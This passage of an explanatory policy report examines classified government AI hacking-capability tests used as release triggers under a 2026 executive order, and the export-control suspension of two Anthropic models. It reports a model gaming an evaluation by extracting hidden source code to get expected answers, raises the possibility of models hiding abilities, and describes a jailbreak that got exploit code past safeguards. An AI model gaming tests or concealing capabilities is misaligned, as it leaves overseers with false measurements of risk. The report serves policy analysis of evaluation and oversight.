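# Secret government capability tests as triggers for AI release, and how they can be challenged

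## How a capability test becomes a release trigger, and what there is to challenge

A capability test is a set of tasks, with scoring rules, that measures what an AI model can do. Developers use such tests to compare their products, and researchers use them to track progress. A test becomes a release trigger when a high enough score leads to a delay, to limits on who may use the model, or to a request that the government see it first. President Trump called for such a trigger in June 2026. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he told federal agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability.

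Test scores are often open to dispute, but when a test only ranks models, only specialists argue about them. Once a release depends on the score, an error can delay a harmless model and lose its developer weeks of sales, or clear a dangerous model that someone then uses to attack a hospital. One way to correct such errors is contestation, which means disputing a test, a result or a decision with someone who can change it. People can only do this if they can see enough of the decision to say what is wrong with it.

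### The parts of a test-based decision

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks a test down into elements that include the task, the exact version of the model, the conditions under which it works (its tools, computing budget and kind of access), the criteria for a good answer and the metric that turns answers into a number. That number does not by itself oblige anyone to act, so a release decision also needs someone to choose a threshold, the score or judgement at which a consequence follows, and someone to act when it is reached.

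In a hypothetical case, a company called Larkfield has built a new model, and a government office wants to know whether the model can break into computer networks.

| Part | Larkfield's case |
|---|---|
| Tasks | A simulated company network. The model starts with one employee's password and needs 20 steps to take over the whole network. |
| Testing set-up | Ten attempts, with a command line, common hacking tools and a fixed computing budget. Larkfield's safeguards, which make the model refuse harmful requests, are off. |
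| Scoring rule | An attempt counts if the model completes all 20 steps without exploiting a fault in the simulation. |
| Threshold | Three successful attempts out of ten. |
| Result | Three. |
| Reasons | A short memo on why the office counted a doubtful third attempt. |
| Consequence | The office asks Larkfield to keep the model from customers for 30 days. |

The numbers are close to those of real tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. When AISI tested a later version of the same model, it finished in 6 of 10. The result can depend on which version was tested, so that is worth asking.

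The set-up can matter just as much. ARC Prize runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, while the other also preserved its reasoning between requests. The two scores measure different things and neither is a mistake, but an 80% threshold would fall between them.

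Developers give the US government's testing centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. That makes sense if the worry is that someone will strip or evade the safeguards later, but the tester learns less about what an ordinary customer could get the released product to do.

When a model cheats on a capability test, its result can depend heavily on how the cheating is scored. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model sometimes exploited the test instead of doing the task, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours with those attempts counted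 as failures, 71 hours with them excluded (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. If a regulator set a threshold of 40 hours, the model would fall below it on the first estimate and above it on the other two.

The office in the Larkfield case could keep any row of the table secret and disclose the rest. If it published the threshold but hid the tasks, Larkfield would know that three successes bring a delay, and could build its own practice network to estimate where its model stands. If it published the tasks but hid the threshold, Larkfield could rerun the test and confirm the score of three, but wouldn't know whether that score was high enough to bring a delay. The office could also tell only Larkfield the result, or announce the delay publicly and withhold the memo from Larkfield.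 Governments already disclose some parts of an assessment and keep others secret. The AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, where for decades officials published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, and kept their methods of assessment classified.

### Four kinds of secrecy

"Secret" covers several situations here, and they differ in who could lift the secrecy.

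Classified material is secret by law for national security, and only people with clearance and a need to know may read it. A developer's own engineers may therefore have no right to see the test that delayed their model's release. There is a real case for keeping hacking tests secret. A set of tasks that shows the point at which a government starts to worry would be useful to an adversary, and an early look at new offensive abilities has strategic value, as Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues.

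A held-out test is kept private to prevent contamination. If the tasks or answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. The test's owner can still publish the method and every score, as ARC Prize does while withholding the tasks behind the two GPT-6 Astra figures. ARC Prize can also release tasks it no longer uses, which a holder of classified tasks cannot do on its own authority.

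Commercial confidentiality comes from a contract. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that OpenAI could waive at any time, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR wrote that the review had changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It also wrote that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

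Some information is unclassified but unpublished. This kind is the easiest to overlook because outsiders can't tell it apart from classified information, but the agency that holds it can choose to publish it. For example, the US Commerce Department's testing centre used to publish reports on AI models and has stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

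One decision can involve all four. Larkfield's office might use classified tasks alongside a held-out set from a university, promise to protect details of the model's design, and not publish its memo. A request for the memo might then succeed even though a request for the tasks would fail, provided that Larkfield knows the memo exists and nobody has marked the whole file secret because part of it is.

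### Who may object, and to what

Larkfield is the obvious challenger, since its model is the one delayed. A rival may also object, either because the office has delayed the rival's weaker model or because the rival believes the office wrongly cleared Larkfield's. Outside researchers may think the test is poor whatever the result. Members of the public, including people who run networks that a hacking model could attack, have an interest in the outcome but usually have the least information. These groups will often want to dispute different things.

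One possible dispute is over the test's construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon its makers intend it to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found pervasive failures of construct validity, according to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026). Critics could question whether success in Larkfield's simulation means success against a real company with defenders at work. AISI's results support this doubt. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in simulations but could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* recounts. Researchers could raise this objection without seeing Larkfield's model, but they would need to see the tasks, or at least a good description of them.

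A tester can still misapply a sound test to a particular model. The office may have used an old checkpoint or misjudged that third attempt. The developer is usually best placed to notice, because it has the model and can run it under other conditions. In July 2026, low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI's staff, so they reran GPT-5.6 Sol with a different harness and published the comparison in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI could do this because it knew the official set-up and its own score. Larkfield could not do the same if it received only a letter with the word "covered" in it.

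The threshold is a separate matter, because retesting cannot show that three successes out of ten is the right one. That depends on how much risk people will accept and for what benefit. Larkfield may want the threshold set at five, and a hospital may want it set at one. Rivals will care about who knew the threshold in advance. This complaint has already come up over the American scheme. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download, were largely left out of the preview.

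Finally, a challenger may accept the test, the score and the threshold but deny that the office has any authority to act on them. This is a question of law, and the challenger can argue it without seeing any of the test's tasks. The other disputes require more information because, as De Mooy puts it, "A developer cannot meaningfully challenge a determination it does not understand."

### Mandatory gates and voluntary schemes

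The government's authority is easiest to argue about when its approval is mandatory. For example, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the regulator approves it, so a refusal is a formal decision with a legal basis, addressed to a named company. In a voluntary scheme, such as the one in Executive Order 14409, the developer may decline to take part, but it may have good reason to participate anyway. The government is a large customer and has other powers it could use against a company that refuses. De Mooy thinks developers have probably concluded that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

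OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 shows how small the difference can be. Following recommendations from the administration, OpenAI initially shared the model only with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information).

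A voluntary scheme is gentler than a mandatory gate for a developer that can really refuse. But it may be harder to challenge for a developer that can't, because on paper the company chose to wait, so there may be no order to appeal and no official who has to give reasons.

### Errors in both directions

Chance alone can cause a test to restrict a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. Suppose Larkfield's office wants to catch models with a long-run success rate of at least 30%, and that attempts are independent. With ten attempts and a threshold of three successes, a model with a true success rate of 20% will reach the threshold about 32% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 40% will fall short about 17% of the time. With a hundred attempts and a threshold of thirty, both error rates drop below 2%. Anyone who knows the number of attempts and the threshold can calculate these error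 rates, even if the tasks are classified.

Other errors bias the score in one direction. Broken tasks make a model look weaker than it is. When METR removed seven faulty tasks in an earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A model may also hide an ability, or the tester may lack the technique to bring it out. METR asked OpenAI about both possibilities and relied on the answers without verifying them. Contamination, by contrast, inflates scores, and METR has found that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings.

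A dangerous model can also be released without any fault in the test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risk.

These two errors are unlikely to get equal attention. Larkfield will know if the office wrongly delays its model, and will have good reason to complain. It has no reason to object to a wrongful pass, and the people at risk may not even know that a test took place. An appeal open only to the developer will therefore tend to correct wrongful restrictions but not wrongful passes. To catch wrongful passes, someone other than the developer must be able to examine the test.

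### Questions to ask of any scheme

- Who holds the test? Whoever has the tasks and the scoring rules can run it again, and perhaps nobody else can.
- Who sees what? The answer may differ for each part of the decision, and for the developer, its rivals and the public.
- Who decides that a model has crossed the threshold, and did the same people write the test or choose the threshold?
- Who can appeal, to whom, and does the restriction stay in force in the meantime?
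- What can outsiders check without the permission of the developer or the deciding body, and could they find a dangerous model that passed as well as a harmless one that did not?

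## The classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Other developers soon had models with similar abilities, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of the order is about defending government networks, hospitals and banks against cyberattacks. The test of AI models is in section 3, which takes up less than a page.

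### What section 3 tells the agencies to build

Section 3 of the order required the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security to set up the scheme within 60 days, by 1 August. The Department of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks. Homeland Security acts through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The departments also had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST.

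Under section 3(a), the departments must "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define advanced cyber capability or specify a threshold score. Because the departments must maintain the process, they can presumably change the tasks or the threshold as models improve, so a developer whose model fell below the threshold in August can't assume that its next model will face the same test.

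The order is less clear about who decides what. After the passage on the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, this means the director determines the threshold, since the previous sentence doesn't tell anyone to determine anything else. The law firm Wilson Sonsini takes it to mean that the director decides whether a particular model is covered. In *CAISI Letter*, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote that the director decides when to share assessments with developers. One person may well hold all three powers, but a developer with a complaint needs to know which official made the decision, and readers of the same two sentences disagree about that.

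The departments are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order has no criteria for what is appropriate, no deadline, and no description of what an assessment must contain. The agencies would comply whether they sent Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, a letter with only the word "covered" in it or showed the full scoring record to a Larkfield engineer with a security clearance. Because the order mentions researchers, the agencies could let outside experts examine the test, but they don't have to.

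Section 3(b) tells the departments to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their own defences.

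In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Covered status is therefore meant to give defenders a head start as well as to warn the government.

The order's 30-day limit and its requirements on confidentiality and intellectual property apply to models already covered. But the government can hardly tell whether a model is covered without testing it, and the order has no time limit for that stage. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no response times at all. Larkfield could wait several weeks for an answer and only then begin its 30 days. The framework may deal with this, but the White House has not published it.

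### Thirty days before what?

In the order, the window ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) gives the order's version. News reports often say instead that the window runs before public release, as *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does.

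Suppose Larkfield plans to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's access could start on 1 September, two months before the public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days without anyone exceeding the window.

Whether the window delays a release depends on how finished the model is when the government gets it. Larkfield loses no time if it hands over a late draft and spends September on its own safety work, but it may lose the whole month if it has to hand over the finished model. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model should give more accurate results, but it also makes a delay more likely. Wilson Sonsini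 mentions reports that earlier drafts of the order had a 90-day window, which could have meant a longer delay.

### No licence and no enforceable rights

Under section 3(c), officials can't read section 3 as permission to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models, so the NSA director can't use section 3 to forbid Larkfield's release, whatever the model scored.

The government may still have other ways to stop a release. Section 3(c) limits only section 3, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Wilson Sonsini notes that the clause doesn't mention export controls, and thinks a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them. Forlini recounts that in June the government effectively used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*,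 argues that the government can use its purchasing to impose the licensing requirement that the order disclaims.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court. Presidents routinely end executive orders with this kind of clause. So if the agencies kept Larkfield's model for 45 days, or never answered its question, Larkfield could not sue them simply for breaking the order. It would need a right from another source, such as a statute or a nondisclosure agreement that the agencies had signed. Wilson Sonsini concludes that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order doesn't define a standard for the decision.

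### The framework that few people have read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a starting date.

The benchmark and the threshold are classified. Trump's order did not designate as classified the framework, a separate document that covers how developers and the government deal with each other. Policymakers had expected to see its details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August. Only companies in the process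 will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

Reports differ on who saw the framework and when. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor reported just before the meeting that these companies and Meta had yet to see details of the framework. Both reports could be right if the text changed after the draft. Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies attended the meeting along with the big ones, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, so they have been relying largely on memory.

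Almost everything publicly known about the benchmark's contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The table compares their accounts, mostly given to Axios, with the order.

| Matter | In the order | Reported from unnamed sources | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold for advanced cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What the two phrases mean in practice |
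| Who decides | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | Officials from several offices take part in the review | Who makes the final decision on a particular model |
| Use by the developer's own staff | Nothing | Limited during the 30 days, with the model in a high-security environment and detailed logs of who uses it | How strict the limits are |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Unclear whether foreign governments qualify | The list of partners |

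The limit on staff access could hurt AI companies, which use their own unreleased models at work. Nolan notes that earlier proposals for governing AI have been criticised for overlooking this internal use. If Larkfield's engineers rely on the new model to write code, a month without it might hurt the company more than a month without sales. But the published accounts say only that access would be limited, which could mean anything from a near-total ban to keeping a list of users.

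The reason for leaving open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, out of a security test is less clear. A developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, so there is more reason to test it before release. The exclusion also covers the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most. These Chinese companies would probably not have given the NSA their unreleased models anyway, but American developers of open models might have.

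The administration has argued that open models lower costs, support academic research and let organisations use AI without sending sensitive data to an outside company. Nextgov reports that on the day of the White House meeting, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a conference that he wanted American open models to become the world's preferred choice. These are reasons not to restrict open models, but a voluntary test need not restrict them. According to Nolan, even companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

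### Is there a numerical threshold?

The order requires a threshold, but the threshold doesn't have to be a number. The reported definition is a description that officials have to apply with judgement. A score alone can't determine whether a model meets it, because the definition covers only closed models and no hacking test can show whether a model is open or closed. If Larkfield published its model's weights, the definition would no longer cover the model, even though the model could still attack the same networks.

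"State of the art" is also relative, so a model covered in 2026 might not be covered in 2028, even though it had become no less dangerous. A developer that knew its own model's score would still have to guess how good its rivals' unreleased models were. But a relative standard would keep the number of covered models small, whereas a fixed threshold of three successes might cover nearly every new model within a year or two as the technology improved.

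In September, sources told Axios that companies still lacked answers to basic questions, including how to approach the government, who reviews the models and what counts as a covered model. One source said the government's definition amounted to telling companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

That account fits several possibilities. The NSA may have a precise number that it has not shared with the companies, in which case the source's description is accurate only for the unclassified part. The director may look at a range of test results and make a judgement. Or the agencies may not have settled on a threshold. There is some weak evidence for this last possibility. The official who spoke to Axios in August said that the framework was complete, but in the published remarks did not say the same of the benchmark. About a week later, Campus Technology wrote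 that the White House science office was still working on testing standards and that officials were still settling the roles of NIST and CISA. The September description itself comes from one anonymous person.

Outsiders can't tell from the public record which of these is right, how many tasks there are, whether the developer's safeguards are on during testing, or how the agencies treat a model that cheats. They also can't distinguish a test with a 2% error rate from one with a 30% error rate, or know whether the agencies have already made and corrected a mistake.

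### The case for keeping the test secret

The administration has not publicly defended the secrecy in any detail. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. Still, there is a serious case for keeping at least the test secret.

A good hacking test resembles real hacking. If the NSA based its tasks on techniques it uses against foreign networks, anyone who read them would learn which techniques it has and could defend against them. If it based them on techniques it has seen adversaries use, those adversaries could learn from the published tasks what the agency had noticed.

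Some tasks might also contain live vulnerabilities, which are flaws in real software that its makers have not yet fixed. Using them would be a sensible way to test whether a model can discover new flaws, because an old, published flaw may already be in its training data. But publishing the task would reveal the flaw to attackers. The danger would shrink once the makers had fixed the flaw and most users had installed the fix, so this is a reason to delay publication rather than keep the task secret permanently.

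Adversaries could also use the test to improve their own models if it were public. Campus Technology makes this point, comparing detailed offensive benchmarks to a roadmap. A hostile government could train its model on the tasks, see where it failed and train it again. A published threshold would give that government a target, and might also tempt an American developer to get its model to score just below it without making the model safer.

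Secrecy could also protect the time that early access is supposed to provide. Cairncross said in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" (CyberScoop, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). If the government announced that a new model had crossed its threshold, spies and criminals would know which developer to steal from while hospitals were still repairing their systems. Federal systems could become targets too, the Congressional Research Service warns, if they collect sensitive model details and cyber-threat data.

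These arguments are strongest for the tasks. They are weaker for the threshold, because attackers can already learn much about what models can do from published tests, including those of the UK's AI Security Institute. They hardly apply to most of the framework, because an attacker would probably gain little from knowing which office a developer should write to, how soon the office must reply or whether the developer can ask for a second test. Even some of the scheme's critics accept this distinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 organisations signed, concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asks for the release of the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

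### One body sets and applies the standard

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that has proposed changes to the scheme, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Suppose the threshold is three successes and Larkfield's model achieves two, but the officials who ran the test still find it alarming. The director could lower the threshold to two, perhaps for good reasons. Because the threshold is secret, Larkfield could not tell whether its model had met the original threshold or the director had lowered it.

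The order offers some protection, because the director must consult other officials, and Axios reports that several offices will take part in the reviews. But the order doesn't require any of them to agree. The choice of the NSA is easier to defend, since few other agencies know as much about attacking networks. Budd calls the NSA's expertise critical, and he also asked the administration to let the Commerce Department's testing centre keep working alongside the NSA and, where possible, publish its research again. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a rival scheme, wants the job to go to a civilian agency whose work the public can see and question.

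Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute points out that the public can't check the quality of the test either. Publishing the framework would not solve this, because the tasks would remain classified and someone outside the NSA would have to examine them.

### Developers cannot plan

A developer that knows the rules can leave 30 days in its schedule, arrange other tools for its engineers and warn its customers, while one that doesn't may find out late that it has a covered model. The administration could answer that section 3(b) lets any developer ask, but Axios reported in September that even companies involved in the process did not know how. The White House told Axios that it "continues to work with industry stakeholders on the implementation of the framework".

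Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it would classify models as national security risks, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. Campus Technology reports that they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and governments towards Chinese ones.

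Cairncross has defended the administration's approach by arguing that AI moves so fast that ordinary regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. He prefers a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and the government exchange information and respond quickly to problems. This is a reasonable argument against writing a score into law, but a less convincing one for keeping the current rules private, because the White House could publish them and issue a new version whenever they changed.

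### Briefed incumbents gain

The coalition argues in its letter that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench their models and help them capture their regulator. The signatories come from both sides of politics and include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group.

The big companies could gain in several ways. They may have helped to write the rules. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to keep running A/B tests (trials that compare two versions of a product) during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. The big companies also already have the security teams and government contacts that a classified review requires. Their customers may also come to see a reviewed model as "government-approved", as smaller and open-source developers told Nolan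 they feared. According to Semafor, firms that the White House has not briefed may stay out of the review because they know too little about it.

The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, denies that the administration is "picking winners and losers". In August an official told Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

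The advantage may be smaller than critics suggest. According to Axios, many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, so they would avoid the 30 days and the limits on staff access. Nolan reports that some people expect the exclusion of open models to help companies that are trying to catch up. If the briefed companies still had no working definition in September, they can't have gained much from knowing it. They clearly did have a chance to comment on the draft and officials they could call with questions. That access could become a larger advantage if the agencies settle the details privately with the same companies.

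### Developments up to December 2026

On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework. By then, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for its release under the Freedom of Information Act, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a separate one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told officials to use "super intelligence" from then on instead of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on the companies' own controls and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates for these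 commitments, including hiring external auditors by the end of the year. An auditor hired by OpenAI might examine how OpenAI controls its models, but the audit would not show whether the NSA's test works.

The agencies behind the classified test published other material that autumn. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office published a statement on discoveries by AI companies that weaken some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies concluded there was no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the affected systems.

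The statement on cryptography suggests one way to handle the benchmark. The NSA could announce that a model is covered and give a general reason without revealing any tasks. Readers would still have to trust the NSA about the result, but they would know that it had made a decision. As of 4 December, there was no report that the White House had published the framework. The task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

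## The restricted releases of Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026

The government intervened in two releases while the agencies were still writing the framework. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The agencies' classified test was not due until August, so officials had to decide both cases on other grounds.

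### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation) blocked requests that looked dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

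According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

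Most of the dates below come from that statement and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relies on unnamed sources for the events of 11 June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have jailbroken Fable 5. |
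| 12 June | Anthropic receives the export control letter at 5:21 pm and takes both models offline that evening. |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public. |

### The legal power

In the letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement extended to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew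 this would happen and wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

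Neither ground fits the case well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals from every country. It's also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user only sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have that power.

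Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the department might respond that access could amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory could train a rival model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. This argument is doubtful, according to the essay, because software engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

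Other lawyers differed on how weak the case was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible, though he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court to annul the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion did not need to know anything about the evidence against Fable 5 to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority.

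### The evidence against Fable 5

Lutnick stated a legal conclusion in his letter but gave almost no facts to support it. Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy, reported that Lutnick warned, in words close to the regulation's, of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

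Anthropic saw a report by Amazon's researchers, which it believed was the basis of the order. The researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's statement of 12 June said only that the model had identified "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Its post of 30 June mentioned the exploit code.

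Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If this is right, the jailbreak let users do something they could already do with other models.

Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards rather than its capability. In the Larkfield case the safeguards were off, so a jailbreak would not have changed the score of three out of ten. It would have made the score more worrying, though, because the public could have used some of the capability that the score measured.

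An unnamed official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, and that models at that level or above would have to go through the administration (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). This is a capability threshold of a kind, but it has no number, and the official described it after the government had acted.

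The government may have done its own testing. A White House official told Politico that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing, he cited no score or test.

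Outsiders could examine Amazon's findings only if someone gave them the report. Anthropic shared it with Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recounts that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. This is decent evidence that officials overreacted, but Anthropic chose Moussouris and ran the comparison with other models itself. Axios' sources said that at least five other companies had contacted officials, and nobody has published what those companies reported.

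On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the people who had prepared them (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting.

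### Was Anthropic asked or ordered?

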